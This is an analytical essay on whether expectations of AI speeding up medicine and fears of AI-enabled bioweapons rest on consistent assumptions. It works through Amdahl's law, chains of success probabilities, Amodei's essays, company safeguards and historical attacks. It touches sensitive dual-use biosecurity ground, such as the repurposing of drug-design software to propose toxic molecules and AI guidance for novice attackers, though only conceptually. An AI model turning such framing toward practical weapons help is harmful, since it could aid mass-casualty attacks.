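# Are beliefs about AI's biological benefits and biosecurity risks held consistently?

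## The two beliefs and what consistency requires

Biologists use two main kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Specialised models trained on biological data predict the shape of a protein or propose a new one. General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, search the literature, plan experiments, write analysis code and suggest why an experiment failed. Both kinds have raised hopes for medicine and fears about weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, says that AI may help scientists design drugs and that some researchers argue people could use the same technology to make dangerous compounds.

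Many people accept one of these beliefs and reject the other. For example, one person might expect AI to end most diseases within a decade but consider AI-assisted biological attacks science fiction, while another fears the attacks but dismisses the promised cures as advertising. Either position may be reasonable, but it may also rest on different assumptions about AI for the benefits than for the risks. Finding out requires stating both beliefs more precisely than the people who hold them usually do.

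The belief about benefit is that AI will make medicine advance several times faster than it otherwise would. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a strong version of this belief, saying that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines partly as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports a recent and blunter form of the prediction, in which most diseases are cured in five to ten years. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease*, reports that drug company executives doubt it because AI cannot bypass clinical trials and regulatory approval.

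The belief about risk is that people will deliberately cause much more harm with biology than they would without AI. It leaves out accidents in legitimate laboratories, which specialists treat separately as biosafety. Amodei holds this belief too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he worries that AI could give a malicious but otherwise average person the ability of a trained specialist.

Two beliefs, each of which a person may accept or reject, make four combinations. The table gives a typical reason for each.

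| | AI greatly increases biological harm | AI adds little to biological harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up medicine | Very capable AI helps whoever uses it, for good or ill | Professional laboratories can exploit what AI offers; would-be attackers mostly cannot |
| AI speeds up medicine only a little | A cure has to pass years of testing; harm does not | Physical work and testing hold back both |

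None of the four is self-contradictory, because medicine and deliberate harm are different activities and AI need not affect them equally. Any inconsistency lies in a person's reasons, when they rely on a claim about AI or laboratories in thinking about cures but drop it in thinking about weapons.

### Terms, and the two paths

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that people can use the knowledge or tools for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by a committee of US scientists, points out that experiments that could make a pathogen harder to respond to can also help researchers develop a response to it.

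Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents disagreement in the field over what the word means. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute means what bad actors could do with it. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model over an earlier one. Under the UK institute's definition, there are many studies of uplift for harm and, by definition, none for medicine. The broad definition covers both, and it suits the experiments because a study of how AI helps beginners in a laboratory bears on both beliefs. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), from Los Alamos National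 Laboratory, makes the same point about its own line of work.

A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals and other physical materials. Much of the skill they need there is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or from a mentor and which is hard to write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives the example of judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and suggests that demonstration may convey such skills better than text. Whether this limits AI is a separate dispute. A bottleneck is the step that most limits the speed or chance of success of a process.

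The route from idea to medicine is long and public. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, divides it into five steps: laboratory research, laboratory and animal tests of basic safety, trials in people, FDA review of all the data, and monitoring once the medicine is on sale. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, phase 2 trials test for early signs of effect, and phase 3 trials test whether the effect holds in larger groups. A medicine has to go through all five steps, and much of the time is spent waiting for biological processes, patients and officials.

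The path from intent to actual harm is less orderly than the path to a medicine, and no regulator has to approve the result. Someone must want to cause harm, gain the knowledge and means, and succeed at the practical work without others stopping them. On both paths, a design on a computer becomes a medicine or a weapon only after someone makes it and finds out whether it works.

### Speed on one side, success on the other

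Claims about medicine are mostly about speed, while claims about weapons are mostly about how likely an attempt is to succeed and how many people could attempt it. The National Academies frame their questions this way, asking whether researchers can now develop a vaccine faster than ever before and whether AI lowers the barriers for those who would create a biological threat. These quantities have to be calculated differently, as two examples with invented numbers show.

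If a medicine takes 12 years to get from first idea to patients, and AI makes 4 of those years go ten times faster but leaves the other 8 unchanged, the 4 years shrink to 0.4 and the total falls to 8.4. The whole process is then only 1.43 times faster (12 ÷ 8.4). Better AI for the same 4 years would hardly help, because even if that work took no time, the other 8 years would remain and the process would be only 1.5 times faster.

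The general rule is Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces to a 1967 paper and which describes how much faster a computation runs when extra processors share part of it. If *f* is the share of total time that AI speeds up and *s* is the factor by which it does so, then

overall gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*),

and however large *s* becomes, the gain never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) works the same sum for chip design: a twentyfold improvement in a stage that takes a fifth of the time yields an overall gain of 1.235 times. It adds a caution that applies just as well to medicine. The rule refutes a careless extrapolation from one stage to the whole; it does not refute large gains, since AI may speed up other stages too, and then *f* is larger.

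The size of *f* in biomedical research is therefore a central question. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divide a hypothetical 36-month research project into 24 months of thinking work and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological waiting time that nobody can shorten. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, which they consider realistic with current systems, the project takes 19.5 months, a gain of about 1.8 times. If future AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold gain, and the share spent waiting rises from 8% to 83%. Their figures come from favourable cases in the literature, and seven of the eight senior researchers they consulted thought the higher estimate too optimistic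 for carrying out experiments. The model project also ends with a published paper, so it excludes the trials and reviews that a medicine must still pass.

Amodei's reply to this kind of arithmetic is in effect a claim about *f*. He pictures AI as a virtual biologist that does all of the research, including experiments, rather than a tool for analysing other people's data. He also expects many discoveries to proceed in parallel. If every medicine still takes 8.4 years but ten times as many are under way at once, the number of new medicines per year may rise tenfold while each patient's wait for a given medicine barely changes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law, for this case, in which the extra capacity goes into doing more in the same time. Someone who believes that AI will speed up medicine should say whether they mean a shorter wait for each medicine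 or more new medicines per year.

Suppose an undertaking has three necessary steps, and a person's chances of completing them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The overall chance of success is the product, 0.045 or 4.5%. AI that made the first step certain would raise this only to 5%, while AI that made the last step certain would raise it to 45%.

Improving a step that succeeds with probability *p* can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/*p*, if the other steps stay the same. That limit is 1.11 for a step people already complete nine times in ten, and 10 for a step they complete one time in ten. An impressive test result therefore means little unless we know how often people already succeeded at the tested step. A model may answer every question about an easy step and barely change the overall chance of success.

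Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build this product into a wider formula for risk:

risk = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

AI can act on any of the three terms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses "efficacy uplift" for a higher chance of success and "volume uplift" for a larger number of attempts. These names come from work on computer attacks, but they aren't specific to computers. The two effects multiply, so if AI doubles the number of people who try and doubles each one's chance of success, it quadruples the expected number of successes. Belief in large risk can therefore rest on two moderate effects, whereas belief in much faster medicine requires AI to speed up nearly every slow stage.

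Multiples can also mislead because they leave out the starting probability. Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Tripling a 0.1% chance gives 0.3% and tripling a 10% chance gives 30%, and these results call for very different levels of alarm.

Together, the two sums show why arguments about AI's general power settle so little. Imagine that everyone agreed AI would soon plan experiments flawlessly and do nothing else. Medicine would speed up a great deal if planning takes up most of the time in drug research, but hardly at all if trials do. Risk would rise sharply if planning is the step at which most would-be attackers fail, but not if they fail at the practical work. People who agree about what AI can do could therefore be in any of the table's four cells, depending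 on where they think the bottlenecks lie.

### What a like-for-like comparison holds fixed

Every claim about AI's effect compares outcomes with AI to outcomes without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes this explicit by first estimating the risk from people who use little or no AI, then measuring uplift from that baseline. The outcome with AI depends on the AI's capability and the user's skill. The outcome without AI depends on the user's skill and the date, which determines what other tools are available. The comparison also requires choosing a measure of effect and a standard of evidence. Consistent beliefs about benefits and risks must therefore assume the same AI capability, date, user skill, measure of effect and standard of evidence. If any of these five differs, a gap between expected benefit and expected harm may come from that difference alone.

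AI capability is the easiest condition to change by mistake when comparing the two beliefs. Amodei's compressed century of medical progress assumes AI more capable than any Nobel laureate, whereas his risk estimate, a doubling or tripling, describes the models of 2025. Comparing the two figures directly would therefore mean comparing different AI systems. His overall position does not depend on this mismatch, because he also makes claims about future risk.

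The date matters partly because the alternative to AI keeps changing. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's threshold for dangerous biological capability compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Measuring harm against that baseline and medical benefit against this year's tools would make the harm look larger relative to the benefit. The date also matters because benefits take time to arrive. The hypothetical medicine above, begun in 2026 and sped up by AI, reaches patients in 2034, so a forecast of benefits by 2030 would not include it.

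The two literatures concern users with very different levels of skill. People who develop medicines are trained professionals with laboratories and colleagues, whereas the company thresholds for biological risk concern "'novice' actors" in OpenAI's wording and people "with basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting from AI, and that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they ask better questions. A finding that AI does little for novices in the laboratory is therefore not evidence that it does little for a drug company or a team of hostile experts.

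The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether AI helps, even within one experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised controlled trial, which assigned novices by chance to work with or without language models. The models did not raise novices' completion rate on the laboratory tasks, but exploratory analyses indicated that novices who had them got further. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found large gains in accuracy on tasks done entirely at a computer. Someone who wants to find an effect, or no effect, can choose a measure that supports that conclusion. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study.

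Regulators want trials to confirm a medicine's benefit before they approve it, but nobody wants to wait for confirmation of a weapons risk before acting. In 2025, several AI companies strengthened their safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about an international assessment of AI. Using different standards of evidence is reasonable when deciding how to act, since a false alarm about a weapon does far less harm than a missed threat, but not when deciding what to believe. Failing to rule out a risk does not establish how likely it is. Someone who treats that failure as proof of coming harm, yet expects no benefit until the first drug is approved, is applying inconsistent standards. So is an enthusiast who counts a promising molecule as a future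 cure but demands an actual attack before admitting a risk.

### Justified and motivated asymmetry

Holding these five things fixed shows how much of the gap between a person's estimates of benefit and harm remains once the accidental differences are gone. Other differences are real. Drug developers are more skilled than most would-be attackers, and medicines face trials that weapons do not. These real differences should then be put back openly, one at a time, with evidence for each.

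An asymmetry between the benefit and the harm a person expects is justified if it rests on a stated difference between the two cases that is supported by evidence. It is motivated if it comes from what the person wants to be true or gains by saying. Psychology aside, the practical test of consistency is whether people apply their reasons in both directions.

People often argue that AI cannot produce a weapon because its designs still need physical testing. The National Academies support the premise, calling experimental validation an outstanding bottleneck in the production of a biological weapon. But vaccine researchers told the same committee that AI had sped up their design work and that large-scale screening and testing remained essential. Taken alone, the need for testing slows both weapons and vaccine development, so anyone who cites it only against the risk should explain why. The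 explanation may well be that a drug company can pay for the testing and has trained staff and legal access to materials, while an isolated amateur does not. That difference would justify expecting more benefit than harm, at least from amateurs. It would matter less for a well-funded group, and less in future if the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* is right that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". Anyone who finds that weakening a reason for fear should also expect some of the same bottlenecks to loosen for medicine.

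A person can consistently expect AI's benefits and risks to differ in size if good evidence supports the difference. Someone who expects both to be enormous may still be inconsistent, for example if they predicted one by imagining the AI of 2035 and the other by reading too much into a test of this year's chatbot. A financial motive doesn't make a belief wrong or a difference in expectations unjustified, so an executive with money at stake may still be right that the risk is small.

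Two beliefs can be consistent and both be false. Someone might expect AI to contribute little to either medicine or weapons because they think skilled manual work will always be the bottleneck in biology. Those expectations are consistent, but if robots learn to do that work, both will be wrong because they rest on the same assumption.

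## Large benefits and large risks: the view of AI company leaders

Amodei and the heads of several other AI companies believe that AI will bring both large benefits in biology and large biosecurity risks. Their main reason is that a system able to reason about biology as well as an expert has learned how living things work, and that knowledge is the same whatever the user intends. If the system can work out why a vaccine experiment failed, it can probably do the same for other experiments. Anyone who expects AI to take over much of the expert thinking in drug research therefore needs a specific reason to think it could not also do this for an attacker.

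### One capability for both purposes

In September 2026, Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, called nearly everything in chemistry and biology "very dual use", because the same information can be used to make a bioweapon, an antidote or a vaccine. *All it will take is one screw up*, OODA Loop's summary of a Financial Times story, quotes the remark, and Chivers (2026) also reports it in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID and has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* that only "a very small tweak" separates some gene therapy research from something harmful. He agrees that many barriers to making a weapon remain.

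The best-known demonstration comes from chemistry, at the drug development company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. Its software proposed new molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. For a talk at an arms control conference, the company's researchers made the software reward toxicity instead, and within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) published the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* as a warning to their own field. They had spent decades using computers to improve health, and the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck" them, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

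Software that steers away from toxic molecules has to recognise them, so in this case the same knowledge provided the safety feature and created the hazard. This is good evidence for the argument as it applies to designing molecules, but much weaker evidence about weapons, because nobody made any of the molecules and the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted. The users were also professional drug designers, so we can learn little from the result about what amateurs could do.

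Chris Bassil, a cancer researcher, made a similar point in *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, published by Asimov Press. Designing a molecule is one step of many, and the difficulty of the others partly explains why AI alone has not produced miracle remedies. Bassil expects the same difficulties to hold back new poisons, at least in the near term. His position is consistent because he applies the same reasoning to AI's benefits and its risks.

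The argument is also incomplete, because it concerns what an AI system can do, while the risk depends on what the system does for the people who use it. A company can try to give some people a capability and withhold it from others. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes such an attempt, in which trusted researchers get access to the latest systems for designing vaccines while the company tries to prevent misuse by everyone else. If this worked perfectly, AI could transform medicine without adding to the risk. Bloxwich's remark suggests why this is difficult. When the same information is useful for both medicine and misuse, a filter based only on the question will either block some vaccine researchers or let through some people it should have blocked.

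### Why Amodei expects tenfold progress

Amodei has worked out both beliefs in more detail than most company leaders. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, he borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, which is how much more gets done when you add a little more of a resource. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots. He applies the idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

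His answer depends on what else the task needs, and he names five things that can limit the value of intelligence. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow however clever the experimenter is. The second is missing data, and the third is that some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, habits and clinical trials, and the fifth is the laws of physics. He thinks the first three matter most in biology, and that human constraints become important once trials begin. He also expects intelligence to loosen some of these limits over time, for example by finding laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

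Despite these limits, Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If talent has been scarce, millions of copies of a system more capable than any Nobel laureate could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years rests on this reasoning. It includes prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, the end of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan.

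The CRISPR example may make the case look stronger than it is, because we know in hindsight that this neglected idea worked. Other neglected ideas would have failed, and researchers in the 1980s would have had to run experiments to tell them apart. Better judgement would have reduced that work, though nobody knows by how much.

Amodei estimates a tenfold speed-up rather than a larger one because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and each needs several rounds of experiments to reveal things researchers could not have deduced. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both are at least a hundredfold speed-up. If a major discovery took four six-month rounds of experiments, for example, no amount of intelligence could bring it below two years. A single year would be too short for even one such discovery, while ten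 years would leave time for five in succession, each building on the last, and for any number of unrelated ones alongside them.

Clinical trials add further delay. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, because researchers need a very large study to detect a small effect. Drugs that work well move faster, and he points out that COVID vaccines were approved in nine months. He thinks his forecast could still hold with delays of about a year per drug.

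In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei estimated that the US or European regulatory process typically takes seven to eight years. He thinks AI simulation or analysis may soon replace many of the slow and expensive steps, such as some animal toxicity tests, and reduce the number of patients researchers must recruit for comparison groups. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept such methods, and warns that without reform AI will overload the system.

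These two estimates of delay make a large difference to the forecast. A medicine that enters testing three years after powerful AI arrives and takes seven and a half years to complete it reaches patients after ten and a half years, just outside the period Amodei forecasts. His medical predictions therefore depend on AI finding drugs with unusually large effects, simulation good enough to replace real tests, or regulators willing to move much faster. He gives reasons to hope for all of these, but they are further predictions, and someone could accept all his claims about discovery and still expect most patients to wait more than a decade.

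### How AI could separate ability from motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that few people have had both. Someone able to cause a biological disaster today is probably a highly trained scientist with a stable career and much to lose, while people who want to kill at random rarely have that training or discipline. He suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated, and that AI will break this correlation by giving everyone the ability.

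Some invented numbers show how much could depend on this. Suppose that in a population of 100 million, one person in 10,000 has the ability and one in a million has the motive. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If the share with the ability rises to one in 100, the expected number rises to 1, a hundredfold increase. If the original experts were only a tenth as likely as other people to have the motive, the starting number would be 0.001 and the increase would be about a thousandfold. In the earlier formula for risk, this is growth in the number of capable attempts, and it could happen even if AI did not help any existing expert.

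There is little historical evidence for a negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei acknowledges that many known terrorists were fairly well educated, but replies that if only able people succeed, the record would consist of able people however rare the motive was among them. This reply is sound, but it also means that the record can't confirm his view. He relies instead on a comparison with crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings, which disturbed people do commit.

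Amodei imagines AI helping such a person roughly as technical support helps someone with a broken computer, by guiding them over weeks or months and suggesting what to try when something goes wrong. This is a stronger claim than saying that AI can recite facts, and he also uses it to answer the oldest objection, that anything a chatbot knows is already on the internet. He says that much practical know-how was never available through a search engine, and that by the end of 2023 language models were already providing information beyond what Google could for some steps.

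Sceptics then argued that theoretical information is far from practical help with the whole process. In reply, he cites Anthropic's own measurements of uplift and says models are probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process. Others object that society can block weapons by means unrelated to AI, above all by making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. He supports screening, but notes that US federal law does not require it, and he regards it as an addition to AI safeguards rather than a replacement.

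Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people may have the means to carry out a biological attack and still not do it. Disturbed individuals are unpredictable, biological weapons may not appeal to them, and they may lack the patience for a project lasting months. He accepts enough of this to bet that attacks won't immediately follow once they become widely possible. But he replies that motives change, that organised terrorists have shown patience, and that even a very rare motive only has to appear once among millions of people over several years. This is a reasonable argument for precautions, but Amodei doesn't estimate the probability of an attack.

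The cases published so far don't much resemble his disturbed loner. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarises five that Anthropic made public in September 2026. In each, scientists were using its Claude chatbot, and their work could have helped someone develop biological weapons. Scientists presumably ask most of the advanced biology questions that Claude receives, so they would probably dominate any such list. Still, the cases fit a secondary worry in the essay, that AI will help people who already have expertise, better than the main one.

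### Comparing the two forecasts like for like

Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word in the second essay and says that this is the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. To that extent, the two forecasts match. It would be strange to think that a system more capable than any Nobel laureate could compress a century of medical progress but could not help a malicious person, and Amodei thinks it could do both.

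Amodei's discussion of biological weapons, however, covers AI systems of different capability. Some of it concerns a future "genius in everyone's pocket", and one scenario, about a kind of organism that nobody has yet made, requires AI far more capable than today's. His estimate that AI doubles or triples the chance of success is about the models of 2025, but he gives no matching estimate of how much those models were speeding up medicine. Someone who believes AI is both dangerous and useful now therefore needs separate evidence that it is useful.

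The two essays also assume different levels of user skill. In the first, AI directs laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students, who are trained in laboratory work. In the second, the user has average ability and no training. Amodei's five limits on intelligence don't include manual skill. This is understandable for medicine, because a drug company can hire people who have it, but it may be the most important limit for an untrained attacker. Amodei assumes that patient, step-by-step advice can largely make up for a lack of manual skill, and we would need trials to find out whether he is right.

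Amodei's main reason for expecting tenfold rather than hundredfold progress in medicine is that experiments take time. When he discusses weapons, he mentions time mostly as the "weeks or months" of guidance and as a test of the attacker's patience. This raises the question of whether he has dropped a limit that was inconvenient for his argument.

His two essays are mostly consistent because they describe different tasks. The first is about making new discoveries, which takes repeated rounds of experiment. The second is mainly about an unskilled person repeating what experts can already do, which takes fewer rounds. An attacker also has no regulator to satisfy. Delay matters differently in the two forecasts as well, since patients are harmed if a cure arrives two years late, while a two-year delay to an attack only postpones the harm unless society uses the time to prepare.

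But delay can also reduce the chance that an attack ever happens. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance each month of giving up, running out of money or getting caught. The chance of lasting six months is then 53%, and of lasting two years, 8%. Beginners make mistakes, and each failed experiment adds time, so whether a project takes months or years could matter a great deal. Amodei mentions patience but says little about how often an untrained person would have to start again. His case would be stronger if he treated repeated failure in the second essay as seriously as he treats repeated experiments in the first.

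For anything new, the difference in treatment is harder to defend. If biology is so complex that even powerful AI must test its ideas repeatedly, that applies to unprecedented weapons as much as to medicines. Amodei says AI might reach the organism in his most extreme scenario "much more rapidly" than the one to few decades scientists have estimated. By the reasoning in his first essay, that can mean a few years but should not mean a few weeks.

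The June 2026 essay makes the comparison more pressing, because if simulation can soon replace some of the physical tests of a medicine, it may also make the need for testing less of an obstacle to misuse. The effects would not be equal, since drug tests have to show that a product is safe for patients, and an attacker does not have that aim. Even so, anyone whose medical forecast relies on better simulation should say how they expect it to affect misuse. Amodei writes in the same essay that biological risks "may soon follow" those that AI already poses to computer security, so he at least expects both the benefits and the risks to grow.

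### Other leaders and governments

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. In July 2026, his company and its sister firm Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, published a joint plan for what they call bioresilience. Google DeepMind lists the possible misuse of AI, global travel and changing ecosystems among the reasons for greater vigilance, and calls AI a critical tool for responding to outbreaks. The two firms had formed more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups over the previous year. Their aims include detecting new diseases sooner by making genetic samples cheaper to analyse, and designing treatments quickly during an outbreak, whether natural or caused by misused AI.

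Hassabis also signed an open letter to the US Congress in June 2026, along with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. According to TechYes (2026), the signatories asked lawmakers to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, because they feared AI would reduce the expertise needed to misuse them. OpenAI had already stated both beliefs in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), where it wrote that the abilities that could speed up drug discovery might also help people with little expertise to recreate biological threats.

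Governments have also come to expect both large benefits and large risks. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 predicted that AI would bring cures for disease and warned that it could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, backed by up to £300 million in funding and commitments of AI models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) presents the lab as part of a race to separate medical breakthroughs from weapons risks.

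Most of these statements are weaker than Amodei's. They are claims that AI could do great good and great harm, and almost anyone can agree with that, including people who expect little of either. Signing a letter about DNA orders shows that a person thinks the risk justifies a precaution, which is reasonable even if the risk is small. Hassabis, Altman and the two governments fit the pattern in that they assert both possibilities, but only a forecast like Amodei's, which gives a size and a period, shows clearly that someone expects both effects to be large.

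### Are both claims advertising?

A cynic would say that AI company leaders claim their products might cure cancer and might also end civilisation because both claims make the products sound powerful, which attracts investors and customers. This charge fits Google DeepMind's plan especially well, since the company warns of a danger from AI and then offers AI as part of the remedy. *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) describes the plan as a bet that models which could create new biological risks can also help prevent them.

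In his first essay, Amodei explains that he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists, and partly because he thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book". This answers the suspicion that companies promote AI's benefits out of self-interest, but it doesn't address the possibility that talk of danger is good for business too.

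The better reply to the claim that the warnings are advertising is that acting on them costs money, and that they invite regulation, which an advertiser would not normally seek. Anthropic runs a second AI system, a classifier, that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Amodei writes that the classifier accounts for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models for users. Competitors can save that money by leaving classifiers out, and he worries that they will. In 2026 he also called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, and for a government power to block models that fail.

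Established companies do sometimes welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors more, but the California and New York transparency laws that Anthropic supported don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That exemption is evidence in Amodei's favour. Signing the open letter is less convincing as a sacrifice by an AI executive, because the burden of screening DNA orders would fall mainly on the companies that sell DNA.

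Amodei's position has also been steady. The blogger Zvi has criticisms of Amodei's essay, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he judged it "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, who don't sell AI models, make the same argument about benefits and risks. They write that the technologies that widen the possibilities for new treatments also increase the reach of possible harm.

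Amodei has held these beliefs steadily and at some expense, which is evidence that he means what he says. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, because a sincere person can still overestimate the technology he has built his career on. That mistake would inflate his forecasts of both benefits and risks, so the agreement between them does not rule it out. His claim about present-day risk also relies heavily on his own company's measurements, so independent trials of how much AI helps people in the laboratory are better evidence than any argument about his motives.

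## Large benefits and small risks

Someone can accept nearly everything Amodei expects of medicine and still think the danger is small. On this view, AI produces ideas, designs and advice, whose value depends on what the recipient can do with them. A drug company can do a great deal with a good idea, but a would-be attacker usually can't. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that AI biology tools are "on track to deliver cures before harms". He doesn't dismiss the risk, since he thinks the tools already let moderately skilled people do things they couldn't before.

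### Why trained teams gain more

Medicine has thousands of teams with equipment, money and experienced colleagues. They can hire specialists for work they cannot do themselves, and when an AI suggestion is wrong, they soon find out from an experiment or a colleague. An attacker has to work in secret with few people, cannot ask outsiders why an experiment failed, and risks discovery with every test.

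A user's chance of success with AI design software depends heavily on how many designs they can test. Suppose, for example, that one design in a thousand works. A company that can test a thousand designs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, about 300 times the 0.2% chance of an attacker who uses the same software but can test only two.

This advantage shrinks as AI improves. Kaelber says that the state of the art in 2022 for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target was one success per thousand designs, and that by 2025 about half worked. At the 2025 rate, the company is almost certain to succeed, but the attacker's chance with two tests rises to 75%. Binding alone does not make a protein a medicine or a weapon. Still, the example shows that the argument from testing is strongest when AI is unreliable, which is also when AI is least useful to medicine. Kaelber expects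 the team size and money needed for such work to keep falling.

Past attempts to make biological weapons better support the view that the risks are small. In *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, a commentary on Denmark's latest assessment of biological threats, Sørensen (2026) notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, yet all of its biological attacks, at least six between 1990 and 1995, failed. Islamic State had hundreds of people working on chemical and biological weapons and spent more than $10 million a year, but it never produced a usable biological weapon. Sørensen thinks both groups lacked practical skill and organisation rather than information. The cult also repeatedly interrupted its work because it feared the police. She thinks current models cannot replace hands-on experience or a research team.

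Biological weapons also have little appeal for most attackers. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience explained to Olvera why biological attacks are so rare. Nobody can aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating your own side first would reveal the plan. Bombs and guns are cheaper and more predictable. AI also makes attacks with those weapons easier to plan, so it does not obviously make biological weapons more attractive by comparison.

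Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. Yet *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the cost and expertise needed for such weapons have been falling sharply for nearly a century. If both claims are right, difficulty alone cannot explain why attacks are so rare, and part of the reason must be that few people want to carry them out. That is reassuring about AI as long as motives stay the same, because AI mainly reduces difficulty.

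### Insiders and state programmes

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni, who has worked on American chemical and biological defence for 40 years, asks whether an angry loner with a high school education could make and release a weapon. He tells readers to assume that the loner isn't Ivins. His doubts about the untrained loner are persuasive, but excluding Ivins leaves out the only person in Olvera's count who killed anyone.

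Estimates of how many such insiders exist vary enormously. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the training and access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 academics, while Michael Montague, who also counted people in industry, estimated 40 to 70 people. Sharkey assumed that only a third of otherwise capable people would work out the approach from published papers, so AI that explained it to the rest would triple his figure. Montague assumed that one person in ten had a certain piece of specialist knowledge, so AI that supplied it would raise his figure to between 400 and 700. Both estimates also account for access to equipment, which AI does not provide. They count everyone able to misuse the genomes, and hardly any of these people want to hurt anyone.

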